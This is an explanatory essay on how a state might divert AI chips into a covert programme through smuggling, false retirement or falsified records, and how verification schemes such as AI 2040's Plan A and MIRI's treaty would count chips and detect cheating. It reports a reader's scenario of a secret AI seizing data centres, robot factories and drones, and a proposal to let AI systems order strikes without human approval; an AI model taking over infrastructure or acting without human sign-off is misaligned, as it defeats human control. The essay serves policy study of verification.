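# How a state could obtain AI chips for a covert AI programme: smuggling, false retirement and false records

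## What a covert AI programme needs and why chips are the thing counted

A covert AI programme is AI development that a state hides from the other parties to an agreement on AI. No such agreement exists, but researchers worried about catastrophic risks from advanced AI have drafted several. Every draft faces an old problem in arms control: a government can sign, declare most of what it owns and hide the rest. With AI, a government would want to hide a stock of specialised chips.

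An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. An accelerator performs thousands of these multiplications in parallel, while an ordinary processor performs only a few. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its output. Running the finished model takes the same kind of arithmetic, a little for each request. "Compute" means both the computing power available to a project and the total number of operations it performs, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication).

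The best-known AI chip is Nvidia's H100, the most widely used one in 2023 and 2024. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips, and newer chips do far more work than older ones, so the number of chips is a poor guide to what their owner can do. *AI Chip Sales*, an open database from the research group Epoch AI, therefore uses a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). The conversion divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (8-bit is a compact number format common in AI work) by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Actual performance can differ from these ratings. Inspectors would count chips, but the danger grows with H100e, so a state that could choose which chips to hide would hide a few new ones before many old ones.

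### From design to data centre

Few firms are involved in producing AI chips. Designers such as Nvidia leave the manufacturing to others. One foundry, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost all advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, base their case for tracking new chips on this concentration. (The H100 is a GPU, or graphics processing unit.) If tracking failed, they argue, governments could still halt production by shutting the few plants involved.

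Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an account of one proposed US–China deal by a writer who contributed to the proposal, goes further and describes control of the chip supply as easy, on the grounds that every relevant designer and factory is in the United States, in China, or in a country that depends heavily on one of them. That seems right for chips from Taiwan but is less obvious for chips that Huawei designs and the Chinese foundry SMIC makes, because the government that might cheat also has power over the factory and its books. Koopmanschap and Barten leave this problem out because they do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home.

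More companies handle the chips after packaging. Server builders mount them in machines, commonly eight H100s to a server, and distributors or resellers may handle the machines before they reach a data centre. Each handover creates a record that someone could falsify. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server builder Supermicro with routing $2.5 billion of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case does not name the company.

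Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. About three quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP also found that TSMC and the memory makers were heavily oversubscribed in 2026, with some customers offering double the usual price. A factory that set chips aside for a secret buyer would be taking them from a waiting customer, who might ask questions.

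### Why count chips and not code or researchers

Besides chips, a covert AI programme needs electricity, buildings, cooling, data, software and people who know how to train large models. A large state can find most of these at home, and monitors would struggle to keep count of them. Code and trained weights are files that can be easily copied, so an inspector who finds every declared copy still can't tell how many others exist. A register of researchers would list their employers but might reveal little about their work. Chips are easier to count because each one has to be manufactured and can be in only one place at a time.

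Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations and six include tracking chip production, but only two include monitoring where AI researchers work. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, calls compute "the most important ingredient" for developing frontier models, though in an essay that also defends US export controls.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, even though data centres are large and do not move. Developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites, so a state could replace one conspicuous building with many less noticeable ones. Secret data centres may be hard to find anyway, while the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Scher and Thiergart would still have monitors do both,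 but rely more on the chip count.

Counting chips has a weakness that inspectors cannot fix, because compute is only a stand-in for the ability of the resulting AI, which is what people worry about. As training methods improve, the same ability takes fewer chips, so a hidden stock that was harmless when the parties signed could become dangerous without growing. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect limits on compute to need lowering over time. Their analysis covers only accelerators and sets aside whether ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards could support a violation.

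### What an agreement would ask of its parties

Under a monitored agreement, states would declare their AI chips and let others check how they use them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds of check in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The first confirms that declared chips do only what their owner says, for example by examining records of the models trained on them. The second confirms that nobody is using undeclared compute, in a known data centre or a hidden one. A covert programme built on secret chips evades the second check, however well monitors carry out the first.

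The most detailed recent proposal is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029. *AI 2040* presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then trace existing chips through customer records and by finding large data centres, which are hard to hide. AI Futures Project expects these methods to account for 98.5% of existing chips. Finally, the governments move the chips to licensed sites where each side's auditors can inspect the other's work.

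Every later check depends on the opening declaration, the first count of existing chips. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways of keeping the count accurate afterwards. Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and leave cameras to check that none are removed. This is possible with present technology but requires letting foreigners in. Alternatively, a monitor can estimate each chip's location from how quickly it answers signals from servers around the world. This is less intrusive, but it fails if someone extracts the secret key a chip uses to identify itself, because another device could then answer in its place.

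With a count in hand, monitors can draw up a chip balance: chips produced, minus chips retired, minus chips located. Whatever remains is unexplained. A government that wanted chips for a covert programme would have to leave a remainder and hope that nobody could follow it up, or falsify one of the entries:

- Smuggling moves chips through front companies or third countries to a place that the records do not show, as C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, documented for Nvidia chips sent to China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.
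- In forced decommissioning, a state makes companies retire chips that still work, so that they leave the records and become available for a hidden site.
- False sales or production records show a buyer who never received the chips, or a factory output lower than the real one.

The general term for all of this is diversion: moving a chip from its recorded owner, place or use to a hidden one.

### What 500,000 H100e could do

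Suppose a state had diverted 500,000 H100e. That fleet would be large but not unprecedented. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts a single Amazon campus in Indiana at about that size at the end of 2025.

An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the fleet's peak rate is 5 × 10^20. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so a common assumption is that they average 40% of peak, or 2 × 10^20 operations a second for the fleet. Over a hundred days (8.64 million seconds), that comes to about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

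The result depends on the number format. The figure of 10^15 is for 16-bit work. The H100's rated speed for less precise 8-bit work is 1,979 teraFLOP per second, almost 2 × 10^15, so a programme that trained entirely in 8-bit, at the same 40%, would get about twice as much computation from the same chips.

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and that of xAI's Grok 3, the largest run known by July 2025, at around 4 × 10^26. The example fleet could do about four times as much as Grok 3 in its hundred days. Comparisons with 2026 runs are less certain because Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. Training compute at the frontier had been growing four- to fivefold a year. If that continued from Grok 3's release in February 2025, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would use around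 5 to 8 × 10^27 FLOP, three to five times what the hidden fleet manages in 100 days, though this extrapolation could be well off. A secret programme could also run for longer than 100 days, and in a full year the same chips would perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP.

The number of chips a cheating state needs also depends on the limit the agreement sets. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared cap the compute of a training run, and the highest cap is a thousand times the lowest. The table uses the same assumptions as the worked example.

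| Training run or limit | FLOP | H100e needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest proposed ceiling | 10^24 | about 290 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | about 6,100 |
| Grok 3 | 4 × 10^26 | about 116,000 |
| Highest proposed ceiling | 10^27 | about 290,000 |
| Example fleet | 1.7 × 10^27 | 500,000 |

A few hundred chips would be enough to break the strictest of these rules, which is why the same proposal would start monitoring at 16 H100s. Competing with the leading companies would take far more, because developers also need compute for experiments and trial runs before they commit to a large training run. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, though it also had to serve around a billion users with them, which a secret programme would not have to do.

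Half a million H100s would also need about 700 megawatts of electricity, roughly an eighth of New York City's average consumption. This follows from Berg and Ho's assumptions that a server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip, and that cooling and other losses in the building add 10%. Epoch AI's rule of thumb, that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips, gives the same answer, since the H100 is rated at 700 watts. Newer chips need less power for the same work. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for 1.7 million H100e, many of them in newer models. At that ratio, 500,000 H100e would need about 560 megawatts.

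The example fleet would be only 2.5% of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, of which perhaps 16 million were running, since installation takes time. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, could match most of the total to a named owner. The stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, which would bring it to around 60 million by the end of that year and reduce the example fleet's share to below 1%.

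These estimates come from company accounts, analysts and press reports, and most of the individual ones have a 90% interval that spans a factor of about two. Epoch AI also does not explicitly account for chips that have gone out of service. Half a million H100e could go missing undetected within that margin, so parties to an agreement would need the manufacturers' own records, probably down to serial numbers, and a separate record of retired chips.

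### Breaking an export control and breaking an agreement

Most of what outsiders know about hidden chips comes from American export controls on China. The US government decides which chips may go abroad and to whom, and a trader who ships them without a required licence breaks American law. China has not promised to follow these rules, so its government breaks no commitment if the chips arrive. Under a monitored agreement, the state itself would have agreed to the rules and would breach them by hiding chips.

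Export controls and an agreement also serve different ends. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes export controls as half of a strategy for widening America's lead in compute, with investment at home as the other half. An agreement would bind both sides. The US government can also change its own rules at any time, so a chip that is illegal to sell to China can become legal without anyone in China doing anything. New licensing reopened a path for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). In November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole, as Dille (2026) reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*.

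Export controls may make an agreement less necessary. Scher and Thiergart suggest that if controls kept America's lead large enough, and the model weights stayed secure, the US could govern frontier AI through domestic law, at least for a while. If an agreement were needed, controls would still help by keeping the chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments would have to take part. Conversely, Baker and colleagues suggest that verified rules on how buyers use their chips could replace some bans on exports to whole countries.

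Past smuggling cases could either understate or overstate how easily a state could cheat on a treaty. Smugglers are mostly private traders looking for a profit. A state could also use its intelligence services, put pressure on its own manufacturers and order companies to cooperate, so the smuggling record may understate what it could obtain. But a smuggler's difficulties largely end once the chips are in China, where the buyer has no treaty inspectors to fear. A party to an agreement would have to hide its chips for as long as the programme ran, with foreign inspectors in the country. The agreement might also include a right to demand challenge inspections, which are visits to sites the state had never declared. The state could refuse a visit, but Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat the refusal as a violation in itself.

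## The case that a shortage of chips would keep a covert programme small

A government that has to hide its chips from inspectors for years has good reason to hide only a few. AI Futures Project and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), two groups that have drafted detailed agreements, think it would also struggle to get many. *AI 2040* says a determined state could have a million H100e or more without being caught, but that this would be too little to matter for a long time because the monitored companies would have so much more.

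*AI 2040* argues that people can't prevent superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every mental task) but can slow its arrival until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), which broke the news of it on 9 July. A slowdown fails if one side carries on in secret, so *AI 2040* has a supplement on covert projects and a branch of the story in which China runs one. According to Astral Codex Ten, it aims for a deal that each government would find worth signing even if it expected the other to cheat as much as it could.

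### How the deal would cut off supply

In the scenario, auditors from both countries are stationed in the chip factories, and every new chip goes to a licensed site. A covert programme could then grow only by diverting chips without the inspectors noticing. Otherwise, it would be limited for years to the chips the state had set aside before the deal.

The limit might tighten over time because chips wear out. In an online discussion of the scenario with AI Futures Project, one reader suggested that most GPUs break after about five years and asked whether the supplement allowed for this. The reader's figure is an unmeasured impression, and a state could run its chips gently or keep spares. But if it is roughly right, most of a stock hidden in 2028 would have failed by the mid-2030s. Astral Codex Ten reports that the authors expect a covert programme to need longer than that, more than a decade,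 to reach an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI rapidly improves itself.

In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, says he thinks about 99% of existing AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. Checking those sites would cost little by the industry's standards. Kokotajlo estimates less than $10 billion for the initial hardware and perhaps an extra 0.1–1% on the cost of each new data centre. He argues that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with projects in the open.

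A state would find it hard to do its secret work on legal chips, because under the plan companies would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters. Monitors are also expected to watch how people use the most capable legal AIs, so using those AIs for a covert programme's research would be risky. The programme would therefore depend on its own hardware.

### What a year of diversion could yield

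The supplement's main estimate is that a Chinese effort begun one year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute by the time the deal starts (80% interval). The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100e.

These numbers are conditional on China running the diversion competently, the United States carrying out the plan's policies competently, and Washington never getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. Washington could still have strong suspicions under the last condition. A discrepancy of a few hundred thousand H100e in the chip accounts would look bad, but sloppy bookkeeping could explain it. A guarded building with a large power supply could have several innocent uses. Undeclared chips running in a building that inspectors had entered would be much harder to explain. The estimate is therefore of how many chips China could divert while still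 being able to deny it believably. If Washington were willing to act on weaker evidence, China would probably have to divert fewer.

How many chips these percentages represent depends on the size of the world's stock. AI Futures Project puts that stock at about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and Epoch AI's growth forecast implies around 60 million at the end of 2026. The table applies the same percentages to both figures.

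| Share of world compute hidden | Out of 60 million H100e (end of 2026) | Out of 200 million H100e (start of 2029) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (bottom of the range) | 60,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.25% | 150,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.75% | 450,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1.4% (top of the range) | 840,000 | 2.8 million |

The median of 1.5 million is 0.75% of the 2029 stock, or somewhat less if the stock had grown further by the time the deal took effect. An early deal would also leave fewer chips to hide, as the table shows. Another reason to hurry, according to the paper, is that covert projects are much more worrying if the deal begins when AI is already speeding up AI research.

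Rough arithmetic suggests why they don't expect more from each route. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the chips smuggled to China through 2025 at 660,000 H100e, roughly a third of all the compute China had, so China's total was about 2 million H100e. If the Chinese government had recorded all of those chips as retired before the deal, and all of them still worked, it would have gained only 1% of the 2029 stock, because the stock grows so fast. Other governments would surely ask why a whole country's older chips had been retired at once.

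Most of the compute in 2029 would be in new chips, so a state with large ambitions would have to falsify sales or production records. If the world's stock grew at a steady rate from 60 million to 200 million H100e over two years, about 90 million would arrive in 2028. China had around a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If it also got a tenth of the 2028 chips, that would be 9 million, and to divert 1.5 million it would have to keep one in six of its new chips out of the records that year. Some factories might manage that, particularly if the government controlled their books, but one in six is a large share to hide. The shares here are guesses, and a China with a much larger chip industry would have more to divert.

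Astral Codex Ten puts the hidden share at 1.5%, just above the top of the supplement's range, but describes it in one place as a share of all existing chips and in another as a share of China's. Of 200 million H100e worldwide, 1.5% is 3 million. If China owned a tenth of the world's chips, 1.5% of its stock would be only 300,000. The supplement's range is a share of the world total, so on the same assumption a hidden 1.5 million would be 7.5% of China's stock. An American official who heard that monitors could account for 98.5% of China's chips would therefore overestimate how much they could track.

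### Half a million chips against 200 million

In the branch of AI Futures Project's story where China cheats, the covert programme has about 500,000 H100e, a third of the supplement's median of 1.5 million. That median does not account for detection. The state has to keep the chips hidden while they run, and a larger stock needs more electricity, more buildings and more people who might talk. The risk of detection is probably why the story uses a smaller number. A story also has to pick one value from a wide range, and 500,000 is well within the supplement's range.

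The hidden stock is 1/400 of the world's 200 million H100e, or 1/200 of the roughly half that is used for AI research and development in the scenario. A covert project has also been estimated to have about 1/30 of the compute that a leading lab had before the deal. This fits the median of 1.5 million H100e if a leading lab had around 45 million. The programme in the story would have about 1/90 of such a lab's compute.

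In AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would be about a year away in an open race when the pause takes hold, but China's covert programme needs more than ten years to reach it. When a reader questioned this slow pace, AI Futures Project answered that compute is a key driver of progress and the programme has very little of it. Researchers test ideas by training models, so fewer chips mean fewer tests. If AIs are doing the research, they also need chips to run on, so the programme has to split its small stock between running them and training test models. AI Futures Project estimates a chance of around 10% that such a project would build AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected.

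Ideas are harder to restrict than chips, and under Plan A companies would have to publish their AI research, so a covert programme could read it. AI Futures Project accepts this leak and tries to reduce its effect by having most of the permitted progress come from more compute and holding back improvements in algorithms (the methods by which a model learns), because a covert programme can't copy a data centre the way it can copy an algorithm. The hidden stock of chips would also become a smaller share of the world's compute as the legal stock grows. After three doublings of the world's compute, 500,000 H100e would fall from 0.25% of the total to about 0.03%.

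But if the deal collapsed, this would let companies restart the race with far more chips than they had when they stopped. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says the parties should then destroy the data centres built after the deal, so that everyone returns roughly to where they were.

A covert programme of this size would be small by the standards of 2029 but enormous by those of 2025. The supplement's median estimate is close to OpenAI's entire stock at the end of 2025. Running at 40% of peak, a stock of that size could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in a hundred days, more than ten times the compute used to train Grok 3. The supplement's argument still holds if a covert programme is dangerous because of its position relative to everyone else. If some fixed amount of compute is dangerous by itself, the comparison with 200 million is much less reassuring.

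### Gathering the chips early

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a stricter plan from MIRI, a research organisation that regards a halt as the only acceptable response to the risk of human extinction from AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until it could continue safely.

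The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues divides training runs by size. It bans any run above 10^24 FLOP, the lowest ceiling among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The ban would have covered models that were some way behind the leaders in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI, and because they consider setting the ceiling too high a far worse mistake than setting it too low.

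To enforce these limits, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones and bring nearly all of them into monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more than 16 H100e together, the equivalent of two ordinary H100 servers, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Seven of Google's newer TPUv7 chips would be enough to reach that limit.

The cap of 16 fits the ban on large runs quite well. At 40% of peak, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second and would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a person with a permitted cluster couldn't easily do a prohibited run. But they would pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so the cap does much less to enforce the rule on approval. Training entirely in 8-bit would halve both times.

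MIRI's rule would reduce what inspectors have to prove. When thousands of companies can keep chips wherever they like, inspectors who find a room full of accelerators still have to establish what they are for. Under the rule, a room with more than 16 H100e is a violation, whatever the chips are doing. A hidden stock of 500,000 H100e would be over 31,000 times the limit. The state could scatter the chips among small sites, but then it would have to train across all of them and keep them all secret.

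Scher and colleagues want this done soon. They argue that the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that hardware will spread, bottlenecks in the chip supply will loosen, and AI will begin to speed up its own development. Growth in the world's stock of compute supports at least the concern about hardware. A coalition starting at the end of 2026 would have to gather about three times as much compute as one that had started when MIRI's proposal appeared.

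Inspectors would begin with continuing physical access to the monitored chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might allow fewer visits and a wider range of permitted uses. The proposal also calls for punishing governments that stay outside the rules or break them. The punishments range from sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to, if needed, disrupting the development of superintelligence. The proposal predicts that most countries would join once the United States and China had, but that another country would catch up, likely within a couple of years, if those two stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere.

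### Where the two plans disagree

AI Futures Project and MIRI both want to take control of new chips at the factory, gather old ones where inspectors can see them, and leave few for anyone who cheats. They disagree about how much compute everyone else should have. AI Futures Project's Plan A would let legal AI advance slowly on a growing stock of chips, while MIRI's treaty would stop the advance. In a hundred days, 500,000 H100e could perform 1,700 times as much computation as MIRI's ceiling allows for a training run. A covert programme of that size could soon have the most capable AI in the world under MIRI's treaty, but under Plan A it would be years behind the companies developing AI legally.

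A reader proposed to AI Futures Project that countries go further than MIRI suggests and dismantle the chip industry altogether. The group replied that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs wouldn't give much advantage under Plan A, but might if legal AI made no progress for a decade while the secret researchers kept improving their algorithms. The reader thought Plan A was more vulnerable, because a secret AI that got ahead could try to take over the huge data centres, robot factories and drones that would exist under that plan. In a world without them, the reader argued, the AI would have to build its own, and other countries would notice. The group said it wasn't obvious which effect would be larger. That seems fair, because the answer depends on how much a clever AI can do with little hardware.

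Plan A and MIRI's treaty also treat research differently. In Plan A it's public, which lets outsiders see what the companies are doing but also lets the covert programme use every published idea. MIRI's treaty would prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, along with research that would make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues see this as necessary because better algorithms would otherwise make a fixed ceiling on FLOP less effective. A covert programme under MIRI's treaty would have to make more of its own discoveries with its few chips. But a ban on research is hard to verify, and MIRI would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

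The two plans also differ on small sites. If 99% of compute is in large data centres, as Kokotajlo estimates, the other 1% of the 2029 stock is about 2 million H100e, more than the supplement's median for diversion. AI Futures Project's plan would trace these chips through customer records. MIRI's limit of 16 would require their owners to move them into monitored facilities, which is thorough but would presumably affect many universities and small firms that have nothing to do with superintelligence. MIRI's proposal therefore depends more on political will, which Scher and colleagues say does not yet exist. *AI 2040* gives its own plan, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening.

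The reader who favoured dismantling the chip industry doubted that a government that feared AI enough to sign an agreement would want to cheat. Another participant in the discussion with AI Futures Project replied that fear affects where the parties set the limit, but each of them still gains by going a little beyond it. If that is right, parties that agree about the danger still need inspections, though their shared fear might make a large covert programme less attractive than a small one.

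### The assumptions that carry the conclusion

The 0.1–1.4% range depends heavily on American competence. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that in its story the United States has unusual foresight and makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they naturally would. Existing export controls haven't worked that well. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e is about 3% of all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025, more than twice the top of the supplement's range. The comparison isn't quite fair, since those chips were diverted over several years and many left a trail, with evidence from indictments and news reports accounting for nearly 300,000 of them. Still, relying on the range means believing that the United States would enforce its rules much better in the year before a deal than it has so far.

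A head start of more than one year would give the state more chips, but not enough to bring the programme anywhere near the leading companies. With the growth used above, chips from 2028 make up about 45% of the world's stock at the start of 2029. A state that had diverted the same share of new chips in every previous year would therefore have a little more than twice as much as one that started in 2028, even if every chip still worked. It would also have to keep the diversion secret for years longer.

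The supplement's estimate also covers only Chinese cheating under American monitoring. China would want the same assurance about the United States, but the estimate doesn't apply there. If the United States still had three quarters of the world's AI compute in 2029, its stock would be about 150 million H100e, and hiding 1% of that would be enough to match the supplement's median estimate. Astral Codex Ten says that the verification works equally well in both directions. That may be true once the chips are in licensed sites, but Chinese monitors would first have to count many more chips than American monitors would.

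The case depends most on the assumption that progress in AI will keep requiring a lot of chips. MIRI tries to keep this true by restricting research, and AI Futures Project by steering companies towards larger stocks of compute instead of better algorithms. Neither expects this to work indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten warns that an AI that needs a data centre the size of a city today may later need only the kind of hardware a university owns. A few scattered supercomputers would then be enough for a covert programme, and the two governments could no longer reassure each other by counting chips.

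## The case that enough chips would escape, or that few would be needed

Some critics of AI Futures Project's plan expect a cheating government to get many more chips than the plan assumes, and some expect it to need very few. Others doubt that anyone would act on evidence of cheating, and still others think the chips in licensed data centres are the bigger danger.

### A government that wants chips to go missing

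*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment piece from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that US controls on chips will not stop China from developing advanced AI. One reason it gives is that many traders seem willing to break the rules for profit, and Malaysia and Singapore have allegedly served as grey markets for Chinese buyers. It compares this to the spyware trade, which brokers and resellers reportedly helped to grow despite regional export controls. Chatham House expects people to get round any single point of control.

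Those traders are evading a foreign government's rules, but the objection gets stronger if the government itself is cheating. Epoch AI's direct evidence of smuggling comes from indictments and press reports, which exist because prosecutors and journalists were free to investigate. If a state diverted chips at home, its own police would decide whether to open a case and its customs officers would keep the records. If inspectors found that chips were unaccounted for, the state could blame criminals.

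AI Futures Project has a partial answer, because its estimate of 0.1–1.4% of the world's compute already assumes a competent effort by the Chinese state. The plan's factory auditors would also help, but only once the deal starts, and the estimate covers the year before. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the team writes that colleagues had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

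An error of a factor of two wouldn't change much. But if the true share were 5%, the state would have 10 million of the scenario's 200 million H100e. That would be over a fifth of what a leading lab would have had before the deal, so the programme would be hard to call small.

Chatham House would also limit training compute, restrict who can use a finished model and for what, and check the identity of cloud customers. Evading all three controls is harder than evading one. But the checks on users and customers would do little against a state with its own data centre, except stop it from getting help from other people's AIs.

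### Doing more with fewer chips

Even a perfect count of chips would lose its value if a small stock became enough for a covert programme. Chatham House considers this a more serious problem for long-term policy than smuggling. Its main example is DeepSeek, which used better memory management and artificially generated training data to help it release a highly competitive model for far less than its American rivals charged. The political scientist Arnold (2025) draws a similar lesson from DeepSeek's R1 model in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. He wants governments to track new algorithms, new architectures (the basic designs of models) and ways of learning from less data, as well as chips and data centres.

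Based on MIRI's estimate of the compute behind DeepSeek's R1, the equivalent of about 1,200 H100 chips could train the model in a hundred days, and a covert programme could easily hide that many. But DeepSeek was catching up with companies that could use the same efficient methods on far more chips. Efficiency helps a small programme reach a fixed level of ability sooner, but doesn't by itself help it overtake competitors.

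A sudden algorithmic breakthrough would be more troubling than steady improvement. One reader told AI Futures Project that researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader quoted the researcher Steve Byrnes, who expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could then train a superintelligence from scratch. Another participant noted that Plan A could make such a discovery more powerful, because holding algorithms back might leave easy improvements for someone to find.

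A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* calculated that if a human brain needs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly what one H100 can do, the covert chip stock in the supplement's median estimate could run at least 1.5 million AIs of that size. The figure for the brain is very uncertain, and nobody knows how to write the software. The author replied that this favours Plan A, because algorithms leak to covert projects and compute doesn't. That is a good answer for published methods, but not for a method the covert programme discovers itself.

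Two replies to the critics suggest that such a discovery is unlikely. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a member of the Plan A team argued that big jumps in architecture have rarely come from work at far below frontier compute. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that the problem is hard. A participant in the discussion with AI Futures Project estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, many of the big companies' improvements would be worth much less to a programme with few chips. Both replies describe how research usually goes, but the critics are worried about an exception.

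The reader who feared a published breakthrough wanted to restrict AI research to people with security clearances and make sharing the knowledge a serious crime. Another participant objected that the American and Chinese governments would still have the efficient algorithm, and either could run it in secret. The reader accepted that this would be very bad and defended secrecy mainly as a way to gain time. AI Futures Project was open to such restrictions if governments had the will, but thought they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Its own plan relies on publication to weaken the incentive to race for new algorithms. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, has reportedly conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown will have to come from regulation.

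Astral Codex Ten says the two governments should get what they need from the deal within a few decades, because counting chips won't work for ever. It warns that stopping technical progress completely might take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown. Another of AI Futures Project's readers suggested that the plan's main tripwire should be the amount of compute a frontier model requires. The parties would keep checking this amount and treat a sharp fall as an alarm in itself. The test could miss a discovery made inside a covert programme, but it would at least show how quickly chip counts were becoming less useful.

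### Evidence without a response

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman accepts that monitoring can help show whether a state has broken a rule, but argues that it can't give either government a reason to stay in the deal as leaders, technology and the balance of power change. Friedman also argues that verification requires trust. The parties would have to trust the opening declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors, the rules on secrecy and the standard of evidence, and trust each other not to use inspections for spying.

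A government that wanted to delay an inspection could dispute any of these. It could say that a building was military, that an inspector was a spy or that a device would leak secrets, and sometimes it would be right. A few weeks might be enough to empty a small site, but probably not one with 500,000 chips. An agreement can treat a refusal as a violation, but the other side then has to decide how to respond.

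Delay might not require bad faith. Friedman points out that private companies own America's data centres, courts rule on property claims and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. A company could presumably hold up inspectors with a lawsuit even if the president was trying to comply. China is better at directing companies but, in Friedman's view, poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military-linked work. The technology isn't ready either. According to Friedman, AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track, although the scenario needs it in about three years.

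Plan A's main deterrent is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China's data centres would be in Canada under the same arrangement. If either side broke the deal, the other could destroy the violator's data centres, but would expect to lose its own in return.

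Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that a government would carry out the threatened strike. Fear of retaliation, which stops each side from attacking in a nuclear stand-off, would here discourage the injured party from punishing the cheat. The strike would have to hit chip factories and robots, or the cheat could soon rebuild, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy. China might also end up worse off. In the scenario it has more than half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but it would have only a tenth as much if both sides were left with the older chips they keep in storage. Forethought suggests letting AI systems order the strike without human approval, which might make the threat believable but would make a false alarm much more dangerous.

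A false alarm is quite possible. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can show that missiles are in the air. Evidence of a dangerous AI project would be more like the verdict of a panel of experts who often disagree. The critique also faults the plan for having no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction, other than bargaining and threats between the two presidents.

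Arnold finds the same weakness in a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, under which rival states would deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project nearing superintelligence. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, or they might miss a new architecture. If progress were fast, waiting for better evidence could mean acting too late, and each side might strike early because it expected the other to. Arnold is describing rivals who rely largely on spying. Inspectors and a shared chip count would prevent some of these mistakes, but someone would still have to interpret a gap in the accounts.

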